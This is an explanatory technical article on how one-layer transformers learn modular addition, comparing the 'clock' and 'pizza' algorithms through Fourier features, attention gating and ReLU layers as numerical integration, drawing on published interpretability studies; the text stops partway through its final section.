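# Why Fourier-based theory does not predict whether transformers learn the clock or the pizza algorithm for modular addition

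## The task, the networks and the question

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. The inputs are the numbers 0 to p−1, so the whole task fits in a table of p² sums. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a neural network's weights and activations to work out what computation it carries out, have used this task as a test case since 2022 because small networks learn it perfectly and are small enough to analyze in detail.

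These networks tend to place the numbers on circles and compute with sines and cosines, even though the training data contain no explicit geometry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks with the same circles can add in two different ways, which it named the clock and the pizza. Several theories explain why circles appear, but it has proved harder to explain which way of adding a given network learns.

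### Inside a one-layer transformer

The network receives each number a as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't indicate that 4 is next to 5. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Grokking* that the network can learn about a symbol only from how it combines with other symbols.

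An embedding matrix turns each one-hot vector into a learned vector, the embedding E_a, which has 128 entries in the standard set-up of Zhong and colleagues. A transformer also adds a learned vector for the position of each token (one item of the input sequence).

Attention then combines the two numbers. An attention head computes a score for each token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to add up the tokens' vectors after a linear transformation. With two tokens, the weights are A and 1−A, where A depends on the difference between the scores. Because the scores also depend on a and b, the result contains products of input-dependent quantities, which the clock requires. In the variant with constant attention, every weight is fixed at 1, so the head sums the two transformed vectors. A skip connection adds the last token's original vector to the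 attention output.

Next comes a layer of neurons, 512 of them at the standard width. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the entries of the vector it receives and adds a constant. That number is its pre-activation. The ReLU activation function passes positive pre-activations on and replaces negative ones with zero. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into p logits, one score for each candidate answer c, and the highest logit is the prediction. Written out, with x(a, b) for the vector after attention:

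pre-activations: h(a, b) = W_in x(a, b) + bias

logits: Q(a, b) ≈ W_L ReLU(h(a, b))

The approximation sign is there because the formula omits a second skip connection, which goes around the neurons. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, removed this connection from a trained network and saw no change in accuracy. "One-layer" means one round of attention followed by one layer of neurons.

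Training uses part of the table and adjusts all the matrices so that the correct logit rises above the others. The remaining entries are the test set. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, and Zhong and colleagues on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for p = 59. Both groups used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

### Numbers on a circle

A Fourier feature is a pattern of weights or activations that follows a sine or cosine of the input. For a whole-number frequency k, the input a is placed on the unit circle at the angle 2πka/p, so its coordinates are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).

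For p = 7 and k = 1, each number sits one seventh of a turn after the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. For k = 2, each step from a to a+1 covers two sevenths of a turn, so the numbers wind around twice and their order on the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Circles suit this task because, on either one, adding b means turning by the fixed angle 2πkb/p from any starting point, and sums that reach p or more wrap around automatically.

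The frequencies k and p−k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is 29 for p = 59 and 56 for p = 113. A network can hold several circles at once, in different directions of the embedding space. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the embeddings had appreciable weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Networks that differed only in their random starting weights each learned three or four frequencies, and these varied from network to network.

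*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust empirical regularity and lists seven studies that found it. That is a little too strong for the transformers of Zhong and colleagues, where only 34% of the successful one-layer runs passed their test for circular embeddings. Some of the other runs arranged the numbers along a line or in more tangled curves. The test was strict, though, because it required each of the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost purely a wave of a single frequency. A network whose directions mix two circles would fail it even if its Fourier features were good. The choice between clock and pizza arises in the networks that have circles.

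### How a cosine picks out the right answer

Both algorithms rest on one fact, which Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, state for a prime p and any nonzero k: of all candidates c, the one that maximizes

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

is the correct sum. A cosine never exceeds 1 and reaches 1 only at whole turns, so the maximum requires k(a+b−c) to be a multiple of p. Since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a+b−c, and exactly one c between 0 and p−1 satisfies that. (A composite modulus can break the argument. Modulo 6, the frequency k = 2 cannot tell c from c+3.)

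The output weights can produce this cosine without any further nonlinearity, because

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) = cos(2πk(a+b)/p) cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a+b)/p) sin(2πkc/p).

Once the neurons jointly represent the cosine and sine of the angle for a+b, output weights that are cosines and sines in c produce the answer. The hard part is turning separate waves in a and b into a wave in a+b, which the clock and pizza algorithms do differently.

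A single frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest logit, but only by a small margin. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the correct answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. With k = 2, those neighbours drop to −0.22, but 5 and 6 score 0.62. Adding the two waves widens the margin because both peak at the correct answer but are high at different wrong answers. The correct answer then scores 2, and the best wrong answer scores 0.40.

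The effect is much larger for the moduli used in experiments. Modulo 59, with any one frequency alone, some wrong answer scores 0.994, less than 0.006 below the right answer. Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their trained networks. Adding plain cosines at those three frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94, a gap of more than 1. A network could also widen a small gap by enlarging its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

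Nanda and colleagues show the same effect in their own network for p = 113. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.961, but scores −0.65 at frequency 52 by direct calculation (the paper prints −0.56, which doesn't affect the argument).

### From delayed generalization to two algorithms

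This line of research began when Power and colleagues, at OpenAI and Google, trained two-layer transformers on tables of operations modulo 97, including addition. In their best-known example, division, the network answered its training examples almost perfectly within a thousand steps but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out examples. They called this delayed generalization "grokking". For addition, they also plotted the output weights of a trained network and saw the numbers arranged in a circle, but they did not work out how the network used the circle.

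Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published a first account of the algorithm online in August 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and the paper by Nanda and colleagues followed in January 2023. On their reading, the network multiplies sines and cosines of a and b to add the two angles. They had good evidence for this. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error sharply, while deleting other frequencies did no harm.

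Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer ReLU transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. The network with ordinary attention behaved as Nanda's account predicts, using the algorithm called the clock. In the network with constant attention, the logit for the correct answer rose and fell with the difference a−b, which adding angles does not explain. The pizza algorithm explains this pattern. The network averages the two points on the circle and gets the answer from the direction of their midpoint. When the points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak.

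### What a theory would have to predict

For one frequency, the idealized logits of the two algorithms are

clock: cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the same for every candidate c and, for odd p, is never zero, so it changes the correct answer's margin but not the ranking of the candidates. Test accuracy cannot distinguish the algorithms either, because Zhong and colleagues discarded every run that scored below 100% on the held-out pairs. Nor can the circles, since they appear in both algorithms.

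So finding Fourier features in a network's embeddings does not reveal what the network computes with them. The question is whether a theory that predicts the features, given the architecture, the width and the training procedure, can also predict which of the two outputs the network will produce. Morwani and colleagues proved that a simplified kind of network must use Fourier features to separate right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin, but they noted that the cosine identity permits more than one algorithm. Other authors ignore the difference between the algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, describes the algorithm for addition as fully reverse-engineered and cites both Nanda's and Zhong's papers for a single account of it.

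Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from comparing different parts of the networks. The embeddings store each number before the network combines the two. An undated project page, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, locates the clock and the pizza "in the embedding space", but Zhong's comparison lists a circle for both algorithms there, and the embeddings are the only place where it lists the same thing for both.

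The first-layer pre-activations, computed after attention and before the ReLU, show how the network has combined a with b up to that point. They contain products of waves in a and b if attention has multiplied the waves, whereas each is a wave in a plus a wave in b if attention has only added them. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared these pre-activations in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had trained. For neurons of one frequency in each network, the pre-activations formed nearly the same flat disc. From this and from hundreds of networks of their own, they argue that the two architectures implement one algorithm.

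Zhong and colleagues distinguish the clock from the pizza by the logits, the output of the whole network. They treat a factor that depends on a−b as the defining feature of the pizza, whatever circuit produces it. The pre-activations pass through the ReLU and the output weights to produce the logits. Two networks with pre-activations of the same shape could therefore still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a−b, if their neurons have different phases (the offsets of their waves) or different output weights. If the pre-activations of both kinds of network form the same disc, that is evidence against the claim that attention multiplies in the clock networks, but it does not establish that their logits agree.

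## The clock algorithm and how attention multiplies

The clock algorithm represents the inputs a and b as points on a circle and adds their angles. Adding the points' coordinates gives a point in the direction of their average angle, so to get the coordinates of the summed angle, the network has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Zhong and colleagues regard attention's ability to multiply as crucial to the clock, so it matters where in the network the multiplication happens.

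### Three steps on one circle

Let w stand for 2πk/p, the angle that the circle of frequency k assigns to the number 1. The algorithm first embeds a and b as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). It then forms the four products of their coordinates and combines them into the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

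Finally, it compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c on an output circle, by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results (a dot product). That gives the logit

Q(a, b, c) = cos w(a+b−c).

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, again with k = 1, 5 is at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 is at (−0.901, −0.434). The first coordinate of the summed angle is 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is the position of 2, so the dot product is largest for c = 2.

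Any algorithm for this task has to do more than add separate contributions from a and b. Suppose the logit for each candidate answer c were a number depending on a and c plus a number depending on b and c. Averaged over all pairs (a, b), the logit of the correct answer would then equal the logit of the answer that is one too high, because in both cases each value of a and each value of b occurs with each c exactly once. The correct answer therefore could not have the higher logit for every pair. In a one-layer transformer, only attention and the ReLU can combine a and b non-additively.

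### Evidence from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues, who called the algorithm Fourier multiplication, gave their network three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and took the prediction from the position of the equals sign. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, like the standard networks of Zhong and colleagues, but the modulus was 113. Training ran for 40,000 passes over the training set, and accuracy on held-out pairs climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000.

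The output weights fit the last step of the clock almost perfectly. With five key frequencies, these weights should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the ten patterns, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the original matrix.

Each pattern corresponds to a weighted sum of the 512 neurons' outputs. If the network uses the clock, that sum should be proportional to cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 · cos wa · cos wb and −43.6 · sin wa · sin wb, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity requires. Across the ten sums, a single wave in a+b explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. In four more networks with different random starting weights, the range was 92.7% to 99.3%.

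The group then tested the account with ablations, which delete or replace part of a network, and measured the effect on the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 · 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs halved it. Deleting those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Keeping only the parts of the neurons' outputs that are waves in a+b at the key frequencies reduced the intact network's loss by 77%.

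A pizza network would probably pass these ablations too. Keeping only the waves in a+b removes the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from a pizza network's output and leaves the output of a clock network, so the loss should also fall.

The fits separate the algorithms better. Over all angles, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages ½. The best-fitting clock formula therefore explains (2/π)² divided by ½, or 81%, of the variance of a pure pizza output. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, it explained 95% of the variance of the logits and at least 93% of the variance of every readout. The network's output is much closer to a clock's than to a pizza's, though it may not be a perfect clock. If a factor depending on a−b caused all of the unexplained 5%, its standard deviation would be about 23% of its mean, compared with 48% for the pizza factor.

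The 81% mark also helps interpret the other runs. In networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the clock formula explained 91% to 99% of the variance of the logits, except in one trained on 80%, where it explained only 63.9%. A pizza factor probably didn't cause this, since single waves in a+b still explained 94% of that network's readouts. The analysis identified only two key frequencies in that run and may have missed others.

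Some later papers have used the clock label on weaker evidence. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) analyzed 100 one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic in two artificial languages with separate number tokens, again with p = 113. They describe the standard network as implementing the clock, and note that other set-ups may produce other algorithms. Deleting the main Fourier directions lowered accuracy by at least 0.961 in each of their models. This is good evidence that the models depend on Fourier features, but a pizza network depends on them just as much. To compare the two languages, they averaged the final activations over all pairs with the same answer, which would hide any dependence on a−b.

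### How one head multiplies

Consider a head that reads from the last token. Let v_a and v_b be the vectors it passes on for the two numbers, and let s be the score of the first token minus the score of the second. The weight on the first token is A = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This equals ½ + ½ tanh(s/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 at s = 0. Substituting this into the weighted sum gives

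A · v_a + (1−A) · v_b = ½ (v_a + v_b) + ½ tanh(s/2) · (v_a − v_b).

The half-sum is the midpoint of the two vectors, which the pizza algorithm uses. In the remaining term, tanh(s/2) acts as a gate that sets how much of v_a − v_b gets through and with which sign. When the scores are equal, the gate is zero and the head averages the two vectors. When s = 2, the gate is 0.76 and the first token gets 88% of the weight. The gate and the difference both depend on the inputs, so this term multiplies two input-dependent quantities.

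A simple case shows that this product contains the summed angle. Let the vectors v_a and v_b be the points on the circle, and let each number's score be a small constant times the cosine of its angle. For small s, tanh(s/2) is close to s/2, so the gated difference is proportional to

(cos wa − cos wb) · (v_a − v_b) = (1 − cos w(a−b)) · (1 − cos w(a+b), −sin w(a+b)).

The right-hand side contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle, but it differs from a clean clock in two ways. The first coordinate has an extra 1, which another head or the neurons would have to cancel. The whole expression is also multiplied by a factor that depends on a−b. This factor is zero when a = b and largest when the two points are opposite each other, whereas the pizza factor is largest when a = b and close to zero for opposite points. A network that combined the two signals could therefore have a more even output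 than either gives alone.

Attention also cannot complete the addition by itself when a = b. The difference v_a − v_b is then zero, so the head passes on v_a whatever the scores are (leaving aside any effect of token position). That vector lies at the angle wa, but the answer requires 2wa, so even a network whose attention multiplies needs its ReLU neurons to double the angle.

The gate's input differs between the two experimental set-ups. For Nanda and colleagues, the last token is always the equals sign, so the score difference s has the form f(a) − f(b). In the main set-up of Zhong and colleagues, the last token is b, which also influences how the head scores both tokens, so s can contain products of functions of a and b. This difference probably matters little in practice, because Zhong and colleagues got very similar results when they added an equals sign.

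### Attention multiplied at two of the five frequencies

In their main text, Nanda and colleagues credit the multiplication to attention and the neurons jointly, without dividing it between them. Their appendix is more specific about attention. In each of the four heads, the weight on the first token followed the form

½ + γ (cos w(a+θ) − cos w(b+θ))

at one frequency, with constants γ and θ that differed between heads. This form explained 98% to 99% of the variance of the weights. The score differences ranged from about −5 to 5, far enough to reach the flat ends of the S-curve. Even so, replacing the curve with a straight line slightly lowered the loss, so the gates worked almost like plain multipliers.

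The authors numbered the heads from 0 to 3. In heads 0 and 2, the vectors passed on were waves of almost the same single frequency as the scores, so these heads formed products at that frequency. Heads 1 and 3 passed on nearly identical vectors, which contained all five frequencies, but their attention patterns were opposite. When one gave the weight A to the first number, the other gave it 1−A. Adding the two outputs gives

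A · v_a + (1−A) · v_b + (1−A) · v_a + A · v_b = v_a + v_b.

The gated differences cancel, so the pair of heads has the same effect as constant attention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to enlarge them.

| Frequency | Heads with scores at this frequency | Variance of the cosine and sine readouts explained by a wave in a+b |
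|---|---|---|
| 14 | none | 93.2%, 93.5% |
| 35 | head 0, which multiplies | 96.8%, 96.5% |
| 41 | none | 97.0%, 97.0% |
| 42 | heads 1 and 3, whose products cancel | 96.4%, 96.4% |
| 52 | head 2, which multiplies | 97.4%, 98.2% |

On this account, attention multiplied at frequencies 35 and 52 only, and the neurons must have formed the products at 14, 41 and 42. Yet the readouts at those three frequencies look almost as much like a clock as the others. That is surprising. A sum of two waves with the same phase can be written as

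cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2),

and a ReLU neuron with no added constant carries the size of the first factor over to its output. If the neurons received nothing but such sums and had no constants, their output would show the pizza factor, and the fits could not exceed 81%. The constants, a slight mismatch between heads 1 and 3, or neurons that mix frequencies might explain the higher figures. The appendix does not settle which.

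Nanda and colleagues also fitted each neuron's output with a degree-2 polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which multiplies at most two of them together. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. These results don't establish that products reach the neurons, because the ReLU creates products itself. By direct calculation, such a polynomial would explain 98.6% of the variance in the output of a neuron with the pre-activation cos wa + cos wb, which contains no product.

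The pre-activations are a better place to look for multiplication by attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock does not arise in practice, citing fits in which the pre-activations are mostly sums of one wave in a and one in b. *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), an educational video about the network by Welch Labs, offers some informal evidence to the contrary. Its notes report more signs of products in attention than in the ReLU.

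### The attention rate

To move gradually between the two architectures, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α, a number from 0 to 1 that they fixed before training. In every head, they replaced the attention matrix M, which holds the weights, with

M′ = αM + (1−α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it has constant attention. For two tokens, the weights on a and b become αA + 1 − α and α(1−A) + 1 − α, and the output of a head becomes

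(1 − α/2) · (v_a + v_b) + (α/2) tanh(s/2) · (v_a − v_b).

Raising α therefore opens the gate and lowers the weight on the sum from 1 to ½. At α = 0.5, the sum has a weight of 0.75 and the gated difference has a weight of at most 0.25. The two can have equal weight only at α = 1.

These weights do not determine what the whole network computes, because several heads can work together. If two heads have opposite score differences and pass on vectors of opposite sign, their v_a + v_b terms cancel, leaving α tanh(s/2) · (v_a − v_b), a pure gated difference. The network can therefore multiply at any α above zero. As α falls, the multiplication weakens, and the network needs larger weights to compensate, which weight decay penalizes.

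Training can also leave the gate unused. If a network with ordinary attention gives both tokens the same score for every input, tanh(s/2) is zero and each head outputs the half-sum. Doubling the weights that produce v_a and v_b gives exactly the sum that constant attention computes. A network with ordinary attention can therefore compute any function that a constant-attention network of the same width can. Weight decay has opposing effects on this solution, because it penalizes the doubled weights but can shrink the weights that produce the scores to zero. Zhong and colleagues did find the pizza algorithm in a network with ordinary attention, though only after several tries and at a width of 1,024.

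## The pizza algorithm and how a ReLU layer carries it out

With constant attention, a head passes on only the sum of the two vectors, so the ReLU neurons must perform any nonlinear operations. The pizza algorithm suits this arrangement because it starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is half their sum, and the only nonlinear operation it then needs is the absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

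### From the midpoint to the answer

With w = 2πk/p as before, the sum-to-product identities give the sum of the two points:

cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

sin wa + sin wb = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

Halving both lines gives the midpoint:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket is a direction that depends only on a+b. The size of the factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and its sign determines the side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. This holds even when the sum wraps around, because adding p to a+b turns the direction by πk, a whole number of half turns.

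Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a clock face. The pairs 2+3, 1+4 and 12+5 all give 5 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one side of the centre. The pairs 11+6, 10+7 and 9+8 also give 5, and their midpoints lie on the same line on the other side of the centre. For an odd p, there is one line for each answer, and neighbouring lines are 180/p degrees apart, or about 3 degrees for p = 59. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

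A network could find the right line by projecting the midpoint onto the line for every candidate c and comparing the lengths. Zhong and colleagues say that this is not common in trained networks. The usual method is to double the midpoint's angle. This turns w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b), the angle of the answer, and it also brings the two sides of the line together, because a half turn becomes a full turn. If the distance from the centre stays the same, the result is

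|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).

The dot product with the point for c is then the pizza output, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c). Since w/2 = πk/p, the first factor equals |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which distinguishes the pizza from the clock.

The factor does not depend on this way of doubling. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times a function of a+b. A neuron that receives the plain sum of two embeddings at one frequency gets such a combination, so the factor is present before the ReLU acts.

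### Doubling an angle with absolute values

To show that absolute values are enough, Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where both equal 1, 0 and −1. By direct calculation, they never differ by more than 0.17. Setting t = w(a+b)/2 and multiplying by the size of the first factor gives

|cos wa + cos wb|/2 − |sin wa + sin wb|/2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b).

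The left-hand side contains only sums of embedding coordinates and absolute values. Measuring the same midpoint along axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the matching approximation for sin w(a+b), so one frequency takes four absolute values, or eight ReLU neurons.

### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The algorithm is weak when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle (are antipodal). On a clock face, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all have their midpoint at the centre but have different sums, so the midpoint does not determine the answer. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Their midpoints lie near the centre, where the lines are close together and small errors matter most.

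The table shows the size of the effect for p = 59. It lists the results of the idealized formulas for the pairs (11, 11) and (6, 16), which both sum to 22. The calculation gives equal weight to the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in Model A, their main constant-attention network.

| Formula and pair | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 | Correct logit | Best wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
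| Clock, either pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.94 |
| Pizza, (11, 11) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.94 |
| Pizza, (6, 16) | 0.027 | 0.931 | 0.133 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

At frequency 3, the numbers 6 and 16 are 30 steps apart on a circle of 59 steps, which is almost exactly half a turn, so this frequency contributes almost nothing to the logits. The numbers are also close to opposite at frequency 44. Nearly all of the contribution therefore comes from frequency 17, and a single frequency separates neighbouring answers poorly. As a result, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong logit shrinks from 1.06 to 0.16. The correct logit is lowest for pairs that differ by 26, such as (0, 26), where it is 0.90 and the gap is 0.07.

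Even so, the idealized formula gets all 3,481 sums right, so a real network can give a wrong answer only when it differs from the formula by more than the gap.

### Isolating the circles of Model A

Zhong and colleagues tested the account with a procedure called circle isolation. They kept only the part of the embeddings that lies in two principal components (the main directions of variation) and left the other weights unchanged. In Model A, each of the first three pairs of components contained one circle.

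With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a−b, as the pizza algorithm predicts for near-antipodal pairs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. Model B, the network with ordinary attention, reached 100% with its first six components, and with a single circle its accuracy did not vary with a−b. Its logits for the correct answer did vary with a+b, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that Model B computes the summed angle almost exactly but compares it imperfectly with the candidate answers when only one circle remains.

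They also compared all of Model A's logits for each isolated circle with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. Even a pure pizza output would score about 80% against the clock formula on the measure that Zhong's group used, so the clock formula's score does not suggest that Model A is partly a clock.

This is strong evidence for the pizza formula in each individual circle. It does not show how the circles work together in the intact network, which answers every pair correctly.

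### Accompanying pizzas

Three more circles in Model A's embeddings are part of the answer. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, and Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers half a turn apart on a main circle are a full turn apart on its accompanying pizza, at nearly the same point.

The midpoint on the doubled circle is cos w(a−b) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), with w still the angle for the main circle. It already points along the line for the summed angle, so this step needs no doubling and no ReLU. The output weights reverse its sign, which gives the logit

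−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c).

For (6, 16) and the main frequency 3, the factor −cos w(a−b) is 0.999, while the main circle's factor is 0.027. When a = b, the factor is −1, so the accompanying circle lowers the correct answer's logit, but the main circle is strongest there and compensates. After isolating the accompanying circles, Zhong and colleagues found that this formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance of the logits.

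The accompanying circles mattered little in the finished Model A. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, and on their own they reached 16.7%. (A footnote also gives 99.7% as the accuracy of the three main circles, whereas circle isolation gives 91.4%. The paper does not explain the difference, which may arise because circle isolation also deletes the small remaining components of the embeddings.) In a constant-attention network after 600 passes over the training set, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to cover the antipodal pairs and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

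### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

The construction with four absolute values shows that a ReLU layer can double an angle, but trained networks use many more neurons. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of one fully connected network, which used 44 neurons for a single circle. Together, these neurons closely approximate 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at the doubled angle with an offset. Zhong and colleagues showed this by evaluating the sum and did not explain why the 44 sets of weights produce this wave.

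Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how a ReLU layer carries out the pizza algorithm in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and studied one of them closely. Each model had 512 neurons and took an equals sign as its third input token. The key frequencies of the model they studied were 12, 18, 21 and 22, and most of its neurons each had a single frequency in both their input and output weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes similar clusters of neurons in Model A, including one at frequency 15, which equals −44 modulo 59.

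Up to scale, a neuron with phase φ has pre-activation cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), and its output weight for candidate answer c is cos(wc + ψ). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. For frequency 12, a straight-line fit to the phases had an R² (share of variance explained) above 0.99.

Given this rule, a sum over neurons with many different phases approximates an integral:

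∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c),

where φ runs over a full turn. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| stands outside the integral because it is the same for every neuron of the frequency. When it comes from a negative cosine, every phase shifts by half a turn, and the integral keeps its value.

Geometrically, the identity means that a neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in the direction −φ, and that it adds most to the candidates near the angle −2φ, double that direction. A single neuron's output is not a clean wave in a+b, but the unwanted parts cancel when summed over a full turn of phases. Yip and colleagues picture this sum as rectangles under a curve, one for each neuron. The curve at the neuron's phase sets the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets its width.

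The four-absolute-value construction is the same sum with only four phases per half turn. By direct calculation, it leaves an unwanted wave with 8.6% of the strength of the main one. With eight evenly spaced phases, the largest unwanted wave has 1.5% of the main wave's strength, and the error approaches zero as more phases are added. The sum therefore improves on Zhong's construction by becoming exact in the limit. The many extra neurons contribute additional phases, which reduce the error.

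Zhong's printed weights follow the rule too. If a neuron's two input weights have length r and direction θ, the doubling rule predicts an output weight proportional to r cos(2θ + 2), where the offset of 2 is taken from the wave that the 44 neurons produce. This formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the 44 output weights. Zhong's network had a different architecture and came from a different research group, so the match is good independent support for Yip's account.

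### How accurate the integration is

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and when the phases are spread evenly, the x/2 part integrates to zero, leaving only the even part, |x|/2 (an appendix of the paper swaps the results for the two parts). The x/2 part is also linear, so it can only add separate contributions from a and b. Consistent with this, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that a network trained with ReLU kept working when other activation functions replaced it at test time, but accuracy fell almost to zero with x or x³, which have no even part.

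For the |x|/2 part, Yip and colleagues measured the difference between the neurons' sum and the integral, relative to the average size of the integral. Over all inputs, the error was 3% to 5% for the four frequencies. They also derived upper bounds on this error without running the network on every pair. The slope of the curve under the integral is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. With the small mismatches between ψ and 2φ included, the bounds were 48% to 70%.

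Yip and colleagues aim for a bound below 100%, the error bound they could prove by treating the integral as zero. Their bound meets this standard but is still more than ten times the measured error, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand why the actual sum is so accurate. The phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as if the phases had been placed at random. The bound has to allow for every wide gap, but in the actual sum, errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

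The pattern was common in the other networks but not universal. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and Yip and colleagues ran the remaining checks on those 100. In 78 of the 100, the doubling rule held with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. Measured errors stayed below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. The account therefore describes a typical constant-attention network, but the detailed tests excluded about a third of the runs.

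*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network and notes that the network's embedding weights resemble those of the pizza algorithm. The theorem proves that such a network exists but doesn't show whether training would find it.

### A constant-attention network with a nearly clock-like output

Yip and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network. The clock formula had an R² of 0.98 and the pizza formula 0.86, even though attention in this network cannot multiply. When they kept only the contribution of the |x|/2 part, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock formula.

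The difference comes from the linear part of the ReLU, which does contribute after all. Besides its main frequency, a typical neuron carried a weaker wave at twice that frequency, with a phase of about 2φ + π. Across the 151 networks, the second-strongest frequency was double the first in roughly 84% of neurons. The linear part passes this weaker wave on, and the output weights turn it into −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c), which is the formula of the accompanying pizza. The factor in front of the clock wave becomes

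|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − D cos w(a−b),

where D is the relative strength of the doubled frequency.

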